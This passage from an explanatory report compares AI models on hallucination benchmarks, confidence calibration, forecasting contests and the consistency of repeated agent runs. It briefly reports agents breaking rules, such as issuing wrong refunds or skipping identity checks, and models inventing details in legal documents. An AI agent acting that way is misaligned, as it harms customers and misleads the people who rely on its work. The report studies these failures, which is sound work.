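| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

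Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more and so has fewer questions left to get wrong. A low hallucination rate is some indication that a model is cautious, but it is almost no guide to whether the model is worth using. When the test launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, at 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, currently has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

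The choice between Fable 5.2 and Argon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L and Argon scores 48 − 2L, so Fable 5.2 scores higher when L is below about 3. Someone collecting leads to check later would therefore do better with Fable 5.2. When L is 9, Fable 5.2 scores −29 and Argon scores +30. These scores assume that both models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the prompt stated a heavier penalty, as the models did in the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

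### Progress since November 2025

The original version of the test gives the clearest evidence of a trend, because Artificial Analysis used it until autumn 2026. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a score of 43 for GPT-6 Astra, with 63% right and about 20% wrong.

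Training on the 600 public questions could explain only a small part of the improvement. Those questions made up a tenth of the test, so a model that had answered 39% of them correctly and then memorised the rest would have gained about 6 points of accuracy, compared with the 24-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

The hallucination rate barely reflects this progress. It was 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus, the earlier leader, and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, even though the share of questions answered wrongly fell by about a third. GPT-6 Astra answered far more questions correctly, but it was no better at declining to answer the ones it couldn't get right.

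Argon improved in a different way. In September it scored 42, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra. It got only 50% of the questions right, but just 7 or 8% wrong. A user who saw only the scores would think the two models were interchangeable.

Argon's results also show how much a rate depends on the questions. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of its test, Argon's accuracy fell from 50% to 48%, but its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%. The old version may have had more faulty questions. If a model answers only when it is nearly sure, an unusually large share of the answers marked wrong will be correct answers that contradict the answer key. This is a guess, since Google may also have changed the model, and the grader may have changed. In any case, the drop in the hallucination rate isn't reliable evidence of a month's progress.

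Within version 1.1, the best score rose from 54, set by Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, to 67, set by Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 answers many more questions correctly, but it also makes more than twice as many false statements. Its score is still clearly higher because each error subtracts only one point, but a hospital might not consider Fable 5.2 an improvement.

At least one prominent ranking now gives some reward for caution. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Compared with Fable 5.2, Argon loses about 3.1 index points through its lower accuracy and regains about 2.7 through its lower hallucination rate, which scoring on accuracy alone would not have rewarded.

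### A test that asks for guesses

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, science, art and sport. Google built it from OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. *SimpleQA Verified*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the version the institute uses to compare models. Epoch AI reports the percentage of right answers, and since August 2026 it has told models in the prompt that they are playing a "guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong.

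Epoch AI made this change because models differed so much in how readily they declined to answer. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. A low score could therefore mean that a model knew little or was cautious. The instruction cut the average share of declined questions from 15% to under 1%.

Asking the model to guess makes the test a better measure of its knowledge, though the test can't then be used to measure how often the model misleads people who haven't asked for a guess. A model that scores 70% under this prompt gets nearly 30% wrong, but it would otherwise have withheld some of those wrong answers.

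Google's own leaderboard uses a different score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c right answers, A attempts and N questions, the score is 2c/(A + N). It gives some credit for abstaining, but one more guess still raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with a score of 0.7, for example, gains on average from any guess with a better than 35% chance of being right.

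### Answers drawn from documents

A model has much less to remember when it is given the right document. Vectara, a company that makes AI search software, runs a leaderboard that tests whether models' summaries are faithful to the supplied documents. In October 2025 the best model had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.7%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Both rates are a small fraction of the error rates on AA-Omniscience at about the same time, but Vectara's test does not measure whether the summaries are factually correct.

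Recall still matters when a model has access to documents, because it affects what the model searches for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that expands the acronym as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing, and may then faithfully summarise irrelevant results.

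Rates per sentence look even more reassuring. In *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations*, Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, reports hallucinations in 0.2% of its own assistant's sentences, 0.7% of Claude's, 1.3% of ChatGPT's and 1.9% of Gemini's. The results deserve some suspicion because Harvey was testing its own product against its rivals. The differences also rest on few errors, about three sentences for Harvey's assistant and 20 for Gemini.

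Even if the figures are accurate, a low error rate per sentence can still leave many documents with an error. If errors were independent, a 100-sentence memo would contain at least one hallucination 18% of the time at Harvey's rate, 50% at Claude's and 85% at Gemini's. Real errors probably cluster, so fewer memos would be affected.

### Legal work with a hallucination check

Tests of professional work usually grade a document against a list of criteria, and a false statement that none of the criteria mention may not lower the score. In GDP.pdf, one such test that Artificial Analysis runs, the grader receives the model's answer and one criterion at a time, but not the source document. In another, AA-Briefcase, the grader is instructed not to fail an item merely because it can't check a cited source. These methods are reasonable for grading whether the work covers what it should, but weak for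 finding invented details.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 adds a separate search for falsehoods. It builds on the benchmark in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), which was designed to resemble how large law firms assign and review work. An AI agent receives an instruction and a set of case documents, and must produce a document such as a memo, a deposition summary or a marked-up contract. There are 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Each has 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria, and three models judge every criterion.

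In the hallucination check, one judge lists statements that contradict the case documents, cite content that isn't in them, or make specific claims about the case with no basis in the file. A second judge then dismisses, merges or upholds each item. An upheld item counts as "material" if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero.

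These are some results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. The last column shows the share of judges who found every criterion met, averaged over all tasks. Tasks with a material hallucination count as zero.

| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Complete passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
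| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Of the top 15 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passes the most criteria but also has the highest rate of material hallucinations, at 1.68 per task. Its documents cover nearly everything a lawyer would want, but they would regularly mislead anyone who relied on them. It might have ranked first on a test that didn't check for hallucinations.

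By contrast, Astra for Law, an OpenAI model, had only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or three or four in the whole test. These can account for very few of its failures, and nearly all the rest come from missed criteria. Tasks had a median of 55 criteria, so if the misses were independent, the model's 94.4% pass rate on individual criteria would produce complete passes on only about 4% of tasks. It passed 20.8% completely, which means the misses are concentrated in some of the tasks. Requiring a complete pass is also strict, since a memo that misses one point out of 55 fails even though a supervising lawyer might fix it in minutes.

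A comparison with AA-Omniscience supports the distinction between factuality and faithfulness. GPT-6 Astra has a hallucination rate of 50% when it answers from memory, but only 0.03 material hallucinations per legal task. Fable 5.2 has the best recall score, but 0.75 material hallucinations per legal task. Recall scores would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing between these two models for document work.

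This comparison calls for caution because the hallucination checker runs on GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. All eight OpenAI entries in the top 15 have 0.09 or fewer material hallucinations per task, while all seven entries from other companies have at least 0.36. OpenAI's models may be much more faithful to their sources, or the checker may overlook mistakes that it would make itself, since Kim and colleagues found that models tend to share errors. Artificial Analysis compared several checkers before choosing this one, and it found minimal bias when it tested whether the three judges of the criteria favour their own model families. A second check by another company's model or by lawyers would make the comparison more convincing.

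The check also does not cover legal correctness. It counts only conflicts with the case file, so it misses invented precedents and misquoted statutes. The criteria may catch some of those errors, but the 0.03 figure does not include them.

### What these rates leave out

Test-makers choose hard questions because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Suppose a model gets 5% of questions wrong but never misses the easiest half. Removing that half doubles its error rate to 10%, though the model hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis similarly removed the easiest questions for version 1.1. Other test-makers will have to do this often, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now take only months to master tests that were meant to stay difficult for years. So Fable 5.2's 12% is a poor guide to how often it is wrong in ordinary conversations, where many questions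 are easier and the model can often search. But ordinary prompts rarely tell a model to abstain, which could make it wrong more often.

Question selection can also distort the ranking. The original SimpleQA favored questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models with the same gaps in knowledge as those four will look worse than models with different gaps. A model whose training data included the test will look better than it should, and Epoch AI suspects this happened with one Qwen model.

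Answer keys also contain mistakes. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking stayed broadly the same. Short factual questions are easier to check than research mathematics, so their keys are probably much more accurate. Still, even a few key errors matter for a cautious model like Argon, whose 2% error rate is about 60 wrong answers out of 3,000. If 2% of the answer key were wrong and Argon answered half of the affected questions correctly, about 30 correct answers would be marked wrong, which is half of its measured errors.

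A model also grades the answers, including whether "25" is close enough to "24.8". Its grades affect the hallucination rate because a partly right answer doesn't count as a hallucination. Jackson and colleagues chose the first grading model because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives did. Occasional grading errors hardly affect a comparison between models that are wrong on 12% and 17% of questions, but they could easily reverse one between models that are wrong on 2% and 3%.

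Nearly all of these tests count every error equally. A wrong heating value for coal coke lowers a model's score as much as a wrong drug dose. The legal test improves on this by separating material errors from minor ones, but it still counts a material error that a law firm partner would spot at once the same as one that would go unnoticed until trial. To estimate harm from any of these error rates, one would also need to know which errors people act on, and the tests don't measure this because they don't involve people.

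## Whether models can tell when they are likely to be wrong

A model that gets 12% of questions wrong would do much less harm if it marked its doubtful answers. Experts could check those and skip most of the rest. Nearly any chatbot will give a confidence score when asked, but the score only helps if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

### Three measures of confidence

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get eight right.

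| Answers | Result | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | right | 80% | 90% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 60% |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | 80% | 60% |

To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. With n_b answers in group b and n in total, the formula is:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

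Model A has 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. Model B has 90% confidence in 70% of its answers, all of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other 30%, of which a third are right. Its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 0.15, which is poor.

Yet anyone with time to check three answers should prefer Model B, because both of its errors are among the three answers it gave with 60% confidence. Model A's confidence levels don't show which answers to check first, and checking three at random would find 0.6 errors on average.

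The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half:

AUROC = P(right answer scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Model A ties on every pair, so it scores 0.5. Model B has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 14 and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so Model B's AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. If Model B halved all its confidences, its AUROC would stay the same, but its calibration would be terrible.

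The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, so Model B's 0.095 beats Model A's 0.16. A model also gets its best expected score when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If it states confidence p in an answer that has a chance q of being right, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

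Model A is an extreme case, but real methods come close to it. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one method gave Llama-3.1-8B a calibration error of only 0.013 on trivia questions but an AUROC of 0.495.

### Fifteen models and one human

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. A quarter involve spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The others are calculations, questions about the exact wording of well-known books, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a probability that they were right. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access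 and one minute per question.

Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, though all of them got more than half the questions right.

Because accuracy affects the Brier score, the last column below gives, for comparison, the score of a model with the same accuracy, a, whose stated confidence always equals a, as Model A's does. That score is a(1 − a).

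| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more useful than giving the same confidence for every answer, and Flash-Lite's was much worse than that. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so largely by answering more questions correctly. The human matched their score with fewer correct answers than either, so the human's confidence was the most informative of the three.

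The gap between 0.103 and 0.105 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model, and one volunteer can't represent people in general. The results do show that recent models can be good at judging when they are likely to be wrong, but also that buyers can't assume a given model will be. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation, but Flash-Lite came last despite being one of Google's newest models in the test. The study predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

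### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This gap depends heavily on the choice of questions, because the models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

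The researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies only in difficulty. A model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and estimates the chance that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real chance comes from US life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the real chance was 92.0%.

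People make the same error, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier. This is awkward for people relying on a model, because they most need a warning on the hard questions.

Models that reason before answering were much better than ordinary chat models at judging how likely they were to be right on LifeEval. Their guesses were barely more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%), but their average confidence was 53.5%, compared with 66.5%. The correlation between stated confidence and the real chance of being right was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. LifeEval may overstate how well all of these models judge their own accuracy, because its questions make their difficulty obvious. A one-year range is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year range,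 whereas a legal question can look easy even when an exception applies.

### When a familiar cue misleads

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026), a case study, used a task of that deceptive kind. Six models read three handwritten exam answers about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer is the most formal, and the 45-year-old's is about ice hockey tickets. When the models had no other context, Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right, with an average confidence of 67%. DeepSeek V4 got 23% right, below the 33% expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 88%.

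For five of the six models, stated confidence did not help identify errors. Its correlation with accuracy was close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. The correlation was negative (−0.14 to −0.27) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which tended to be slightly more confident when they were wrong. Only Fable 5 had a positive correlation, and it was weak (0.12).

The result is striking, but the task is very narrow. All 3,225 scored responses concern the same three short texts, in which the usual link between formal writing and age doesn't hold. Any judge who relies on a normally reliable cue will be confidently wrong when it fails. People might do just as badly, but Lee had no human raters for comparison. The study provides good evidence that confidence can fail completely as a guide to accuracy when a familiar cue misleads, but almost none about how often this happens.

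Models do better on trivia, where two recent ones reached an AUROC of about 0.95 in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). Research mathematics falls in between. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that when a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher rating about 71% of the time. This may understate how well the model can tell what it can solve, because it had already excluded the problems it thought it was unlikely to settle.

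### Asking the model

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is just more generated text, and that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often it is right. This is a good reason to be suspicious of stated confidence, but it can't be a complete account, because stated confidence worked well on trivia.

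Meyer and colleagues compared three methods on 99 trivia questions. The model either stated a confidence along with its answer, judged in a separate step whether the answer was true, or answered three more times so the researchers could count how many of the new answers agreed.

| AUROC | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Separate judgment of the answer | 0.920 | 0.959 |
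| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the small differences mean little. The weakness of agreement is clearer.

When Meyer and colleagues rephrased the request for a separate judgment without changing its meaning, 4% to 9% of answers moved across an 80% threshold. They also found that the answer key marked several correct answers wrong. Fixing the key raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%. Such errors make confident correct answers look like overconfidence, so some published results probably make models look worse than they are.

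Training can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and stayed at high values even when wrong. Reinforcement learning with a Brier penalty reduced the calibration error of one of them, Qwen3-8B, but didn't raise its AUROC. The model had only shifted between a few high values. Granite had the same problem with "I don't know" on open-ended mathematics. Training has little chance to teach a model when low confidence is right if the model almost never expresses it.

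Wang and colleagues' remedy also resembles the one for Granite. They first trained the model on example responses whose confidence values covered the whole scale, then applied reinforcement learning. This improved calibration and discrimination with all five versions of reinforcement learning they tried.

### Sampling several answers

If a model gives a different answer each time, it is probably guessing. Simply comparing the wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, a method that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and that became widely known in 2024, therefore groups the sampled answers by meaning. If a share p_c of the samples has meaning c, then:

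semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Ten samples with the same meaning give an entropy of zero. If five samples have one meaning, three have another and two have a third, the entropy is about 1.5 bits, and the user should be wary.

The method can catch an invented birthday that changes from one sample to the next, but not a misconception that the model repeats every time, because the entropy is then zero. Models repeat their errors fairly often. In the trivia study, four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight recurred in all three extra answers. Meyer and colleagues compared normalised wording rather than meaning, but semantic entropy would have missed these errors too. Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

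### Reading the model's internal state

A model's internal activity can be a better guide to whether it will be right than the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times and measured how often it was right. They trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict that success rate from the model's internal activity just before it answered. In the best-documented case, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, the predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.80.

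The activity that predicted stated confidence was almost unrelated to the activity that predicted accuracy. When the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response, the two were opposed.

Miao and Ungar then used the probe's estimate to adjust the model's activity while it stated its confidence. On a mathematics test, this reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

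They conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong and fails to report it, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. The probe had the advantage of learning from thousands of graded answers, which the model's stated confidence did not, and it may be detecting that a question is difficult rather than any doubt about a particular answer. Still, the model's internal activity does contain usable information about likely errors, as Nguyen and colleagues also found with unanswerable questions. The practical obstacle is that a company can read the internal activity of its own models, but its customers usually can't. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds for the largest models.

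### Corrections from outside, and what they guarantee

A developer can also correct a model's confidence afterwards, using questions with known answers. Temperature scaling uses a single factor to make all of the model's probabilities more or less extreme, which can fix general overconfidence. But any correction that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it won't help find the errors.

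Conformal methods give the user a list of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%, instead of a single answer with a confidence level. Suppose a developer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers and records the probability that the model gave to the correct option on each. The 90th highest of these probabilities is 15%. For a new question, the software then lists every option to which the model gives at least 15%.

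If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability the model gives its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that it ranks in the top 90, which puts the correct option on the list.

This works even if the model's probabilities are bad, but a bad model produces long lists, and a list of all four options is useless. The guarantee also requires the new question to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that nothing about how they arose sets it apart. This condition fails if users start asking harder questions or the facts change. Even when it holds, 90% is an average over all questions. A system could meet it with lists that include the right answer for 97% of the easy four-fifths of questions but only 62% of the hard fifth, and the lower figure is the relevant one for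 a doctor with a difficult patient.

### Trading coverage for error

The main use of a confidence score is to decide which answers to show and which to send to a person. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, 400 with 95% confidence, 200 with 85%, 200 with 70% and 200 with 50%. Raising the confidence threshold for showing an answer reduces both the error rate and coverage, the share of questions that the model answers unaided.

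| Minimum confidence | Answers shown | Errors among them | Answers sent to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1,000 | 210 (21%) | 0 |
| 70% | 800 | 110 (14%) | 200 |
| 85% | 600 | 50 (8%) | 400 |
| 95% | 400 | 20 (5%) | 600 |

If the staff can review 400 answers and fix every error they see, they should set the threshold at 85%, which leaves 50 errors. Reviewing 400 answers chosen at random would leave 126. A model that gives 79% confidence for every answer would also be perfectly calibrated, but the staff could do no better with it than by choosing answers at random.

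Each further reduction in errors takes more reviewing. Reviewing the 200 least confident answers catches 100 errors. Raising the review threshold from 85% to 95% confidence adds another 200 reviews but catches only 30 more errors. The last 20 errors are spread over 400 answers that look equally safe, so removing them means checking every answer.

In the trivia study, withholding DeepSeek's less certain answers greatly reduced the error rate among those shown. The error rate for all its answers was 9.1%. Averaged over all possible thresholds for showing an answer, the rate fell to 0.9% using the model's stated confidence and 4.6% using agreement between samples.

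However, a threshold that works on one kind of question may not work on another. If the questions get harder and answers given with 85% confidence are right only 60% of the time, those 200 answers contain 80 errors instead of 30, but the displayed confidence is still 85%. Terven and colleagues' selector had this problem on its second set of questions. An organisation should therefore test a threshold on a sample of its own recent work, and repeat the test when the work or the model changes.

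### Forecasting

Questions about the future are a good test of confidence because the answers aren't in the training data and can't be looked up. A forecaster has to judge how much confidence the evidence supports, and a proper scoring rule penalizes both too much and too little.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same events, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. The bots can search the news but can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on other questions and combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median. It does the same for the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

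score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

Here p is the probability that each team gave to what happened. If the bots gave 60% and the professionals gave 75%, the bots score −22.

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question over 93 questions. On yes-or-no questions, a lead of that size means giving the actual outcome about 22% more probability, such as 61% instead of 50%. The lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points for summer 2026, a statistical tie (p = 0.935).

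The spring tie doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, because the result, from 99 questions, was compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. But the earlier 20-point lead is clearly gone. Metaculus noted in 2025 that the professionals had access to AI tools for their own research.

Other contests have produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. That comparison is weaker because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate. In the Metaculus Cup, open to people and machines, an AI came third in spring 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters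 Are Here*. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) showed that a bot was leading the summer contest on August 20. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so the exact order depends heavily on luck.

These results come from the best purpose-built systems, which typically run many searches and combine several forecasts. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. A simpler bot that Metaculus built from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a news search came 33rd of the 54 most active participants in the spring Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Its older model may explain part of that gap. Even so, someone who asks a chatbot how likely an event is uses a system closer to the simple bot than to the winners, and usually has no record of its past forecasts to judge it by.

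## Whether the same task gives the same result each time

A system's track record is a guide to its future performance only if it keeps behaving as it did when it was measured. Most tests run each task once, so they can't distinguish a model that has mastered a task from one that got lucky. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's AI agent that approves the same refund request under the same policy in three attempts out of five, so two customers in identical situations could get opposite answers.

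### Running every task five times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and each answer must match the key exactly. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

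Each agent attempted each task five times. A setting called "temperature" controls how randomly the software picks the next token, and the researchers set it to zero where they could. The results still varied, because tiny numerical differences on the servers can change which token is ranked most likely.

The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, using the kinds of typos and abbreviations a real user might. They made some of the agents' tools fail and changed data formats, for instance from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

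The twelve metrics fall under four dimensions:

- Consistency measures whether repeated runs reach the same result, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.
- Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and the Brier score.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

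The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### Outcome consistency and pass^k

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, then:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome was the same every time. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page on GAIA, the least accurate model, which got 12.9% right, ties for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. The consistency score therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

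A task loses 0.64 if its five runs split four to one and 0.96 if they split three to two, so a score of 0.84 means that 17% to 25% of tasks had mixed results. The most accurate model on GAIA also scored 0.84, with an accuracy of 79.2%, so it must have succeeded in all five runs on between 59% and 74% of the questions.

A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run, the chance that all eight runs succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The more common pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, which here is almost 100%. For an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, both figures are 90%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep the best one, but not to a customer who gets only one conversation.

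The blog post *build for reliability* reports that on τ-bench's original retail tasks, the best agents succeeded on fewer than 50% of tasks in a single run and fewer than 25% in all eight runs. If every run had been a coin toss, the agents would have passed only about 0.4% of tasks all eight times. So they could probably do a fair number of tasks nearly every time, and much of their single-run success rate came from tasks they could do only sometimes.

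### What improved and what didn't

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the results for all 15 models, averaged over the two benchmarks. Every score except accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Lowest | Highest | Most accurate model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
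| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Rule-following | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are clearly better calibrated and break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Consistency and discrimination have barely improved. For example, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, lists 62.8% accuracy on GAIA but an outcome consistency of only 0.60, so 42% to 63% of the questions had mixed results. The model did better on τ-bench, where an agent has fewer actions available.

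Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

The discrimination result is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to review only the doubtful cases. The most accurate model's AUROC was 0.54, close to chance (0.5), whereas two recent models reached about 0.95 on trivia. On GAIA, the most accurate model would have earned a better Brier score by stating 79% confidence in every answer. An agent can fail in many more ways than a model answering trivia questions, and it may never notice that it relied on a bad web page.

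### Rewordings and broken tools

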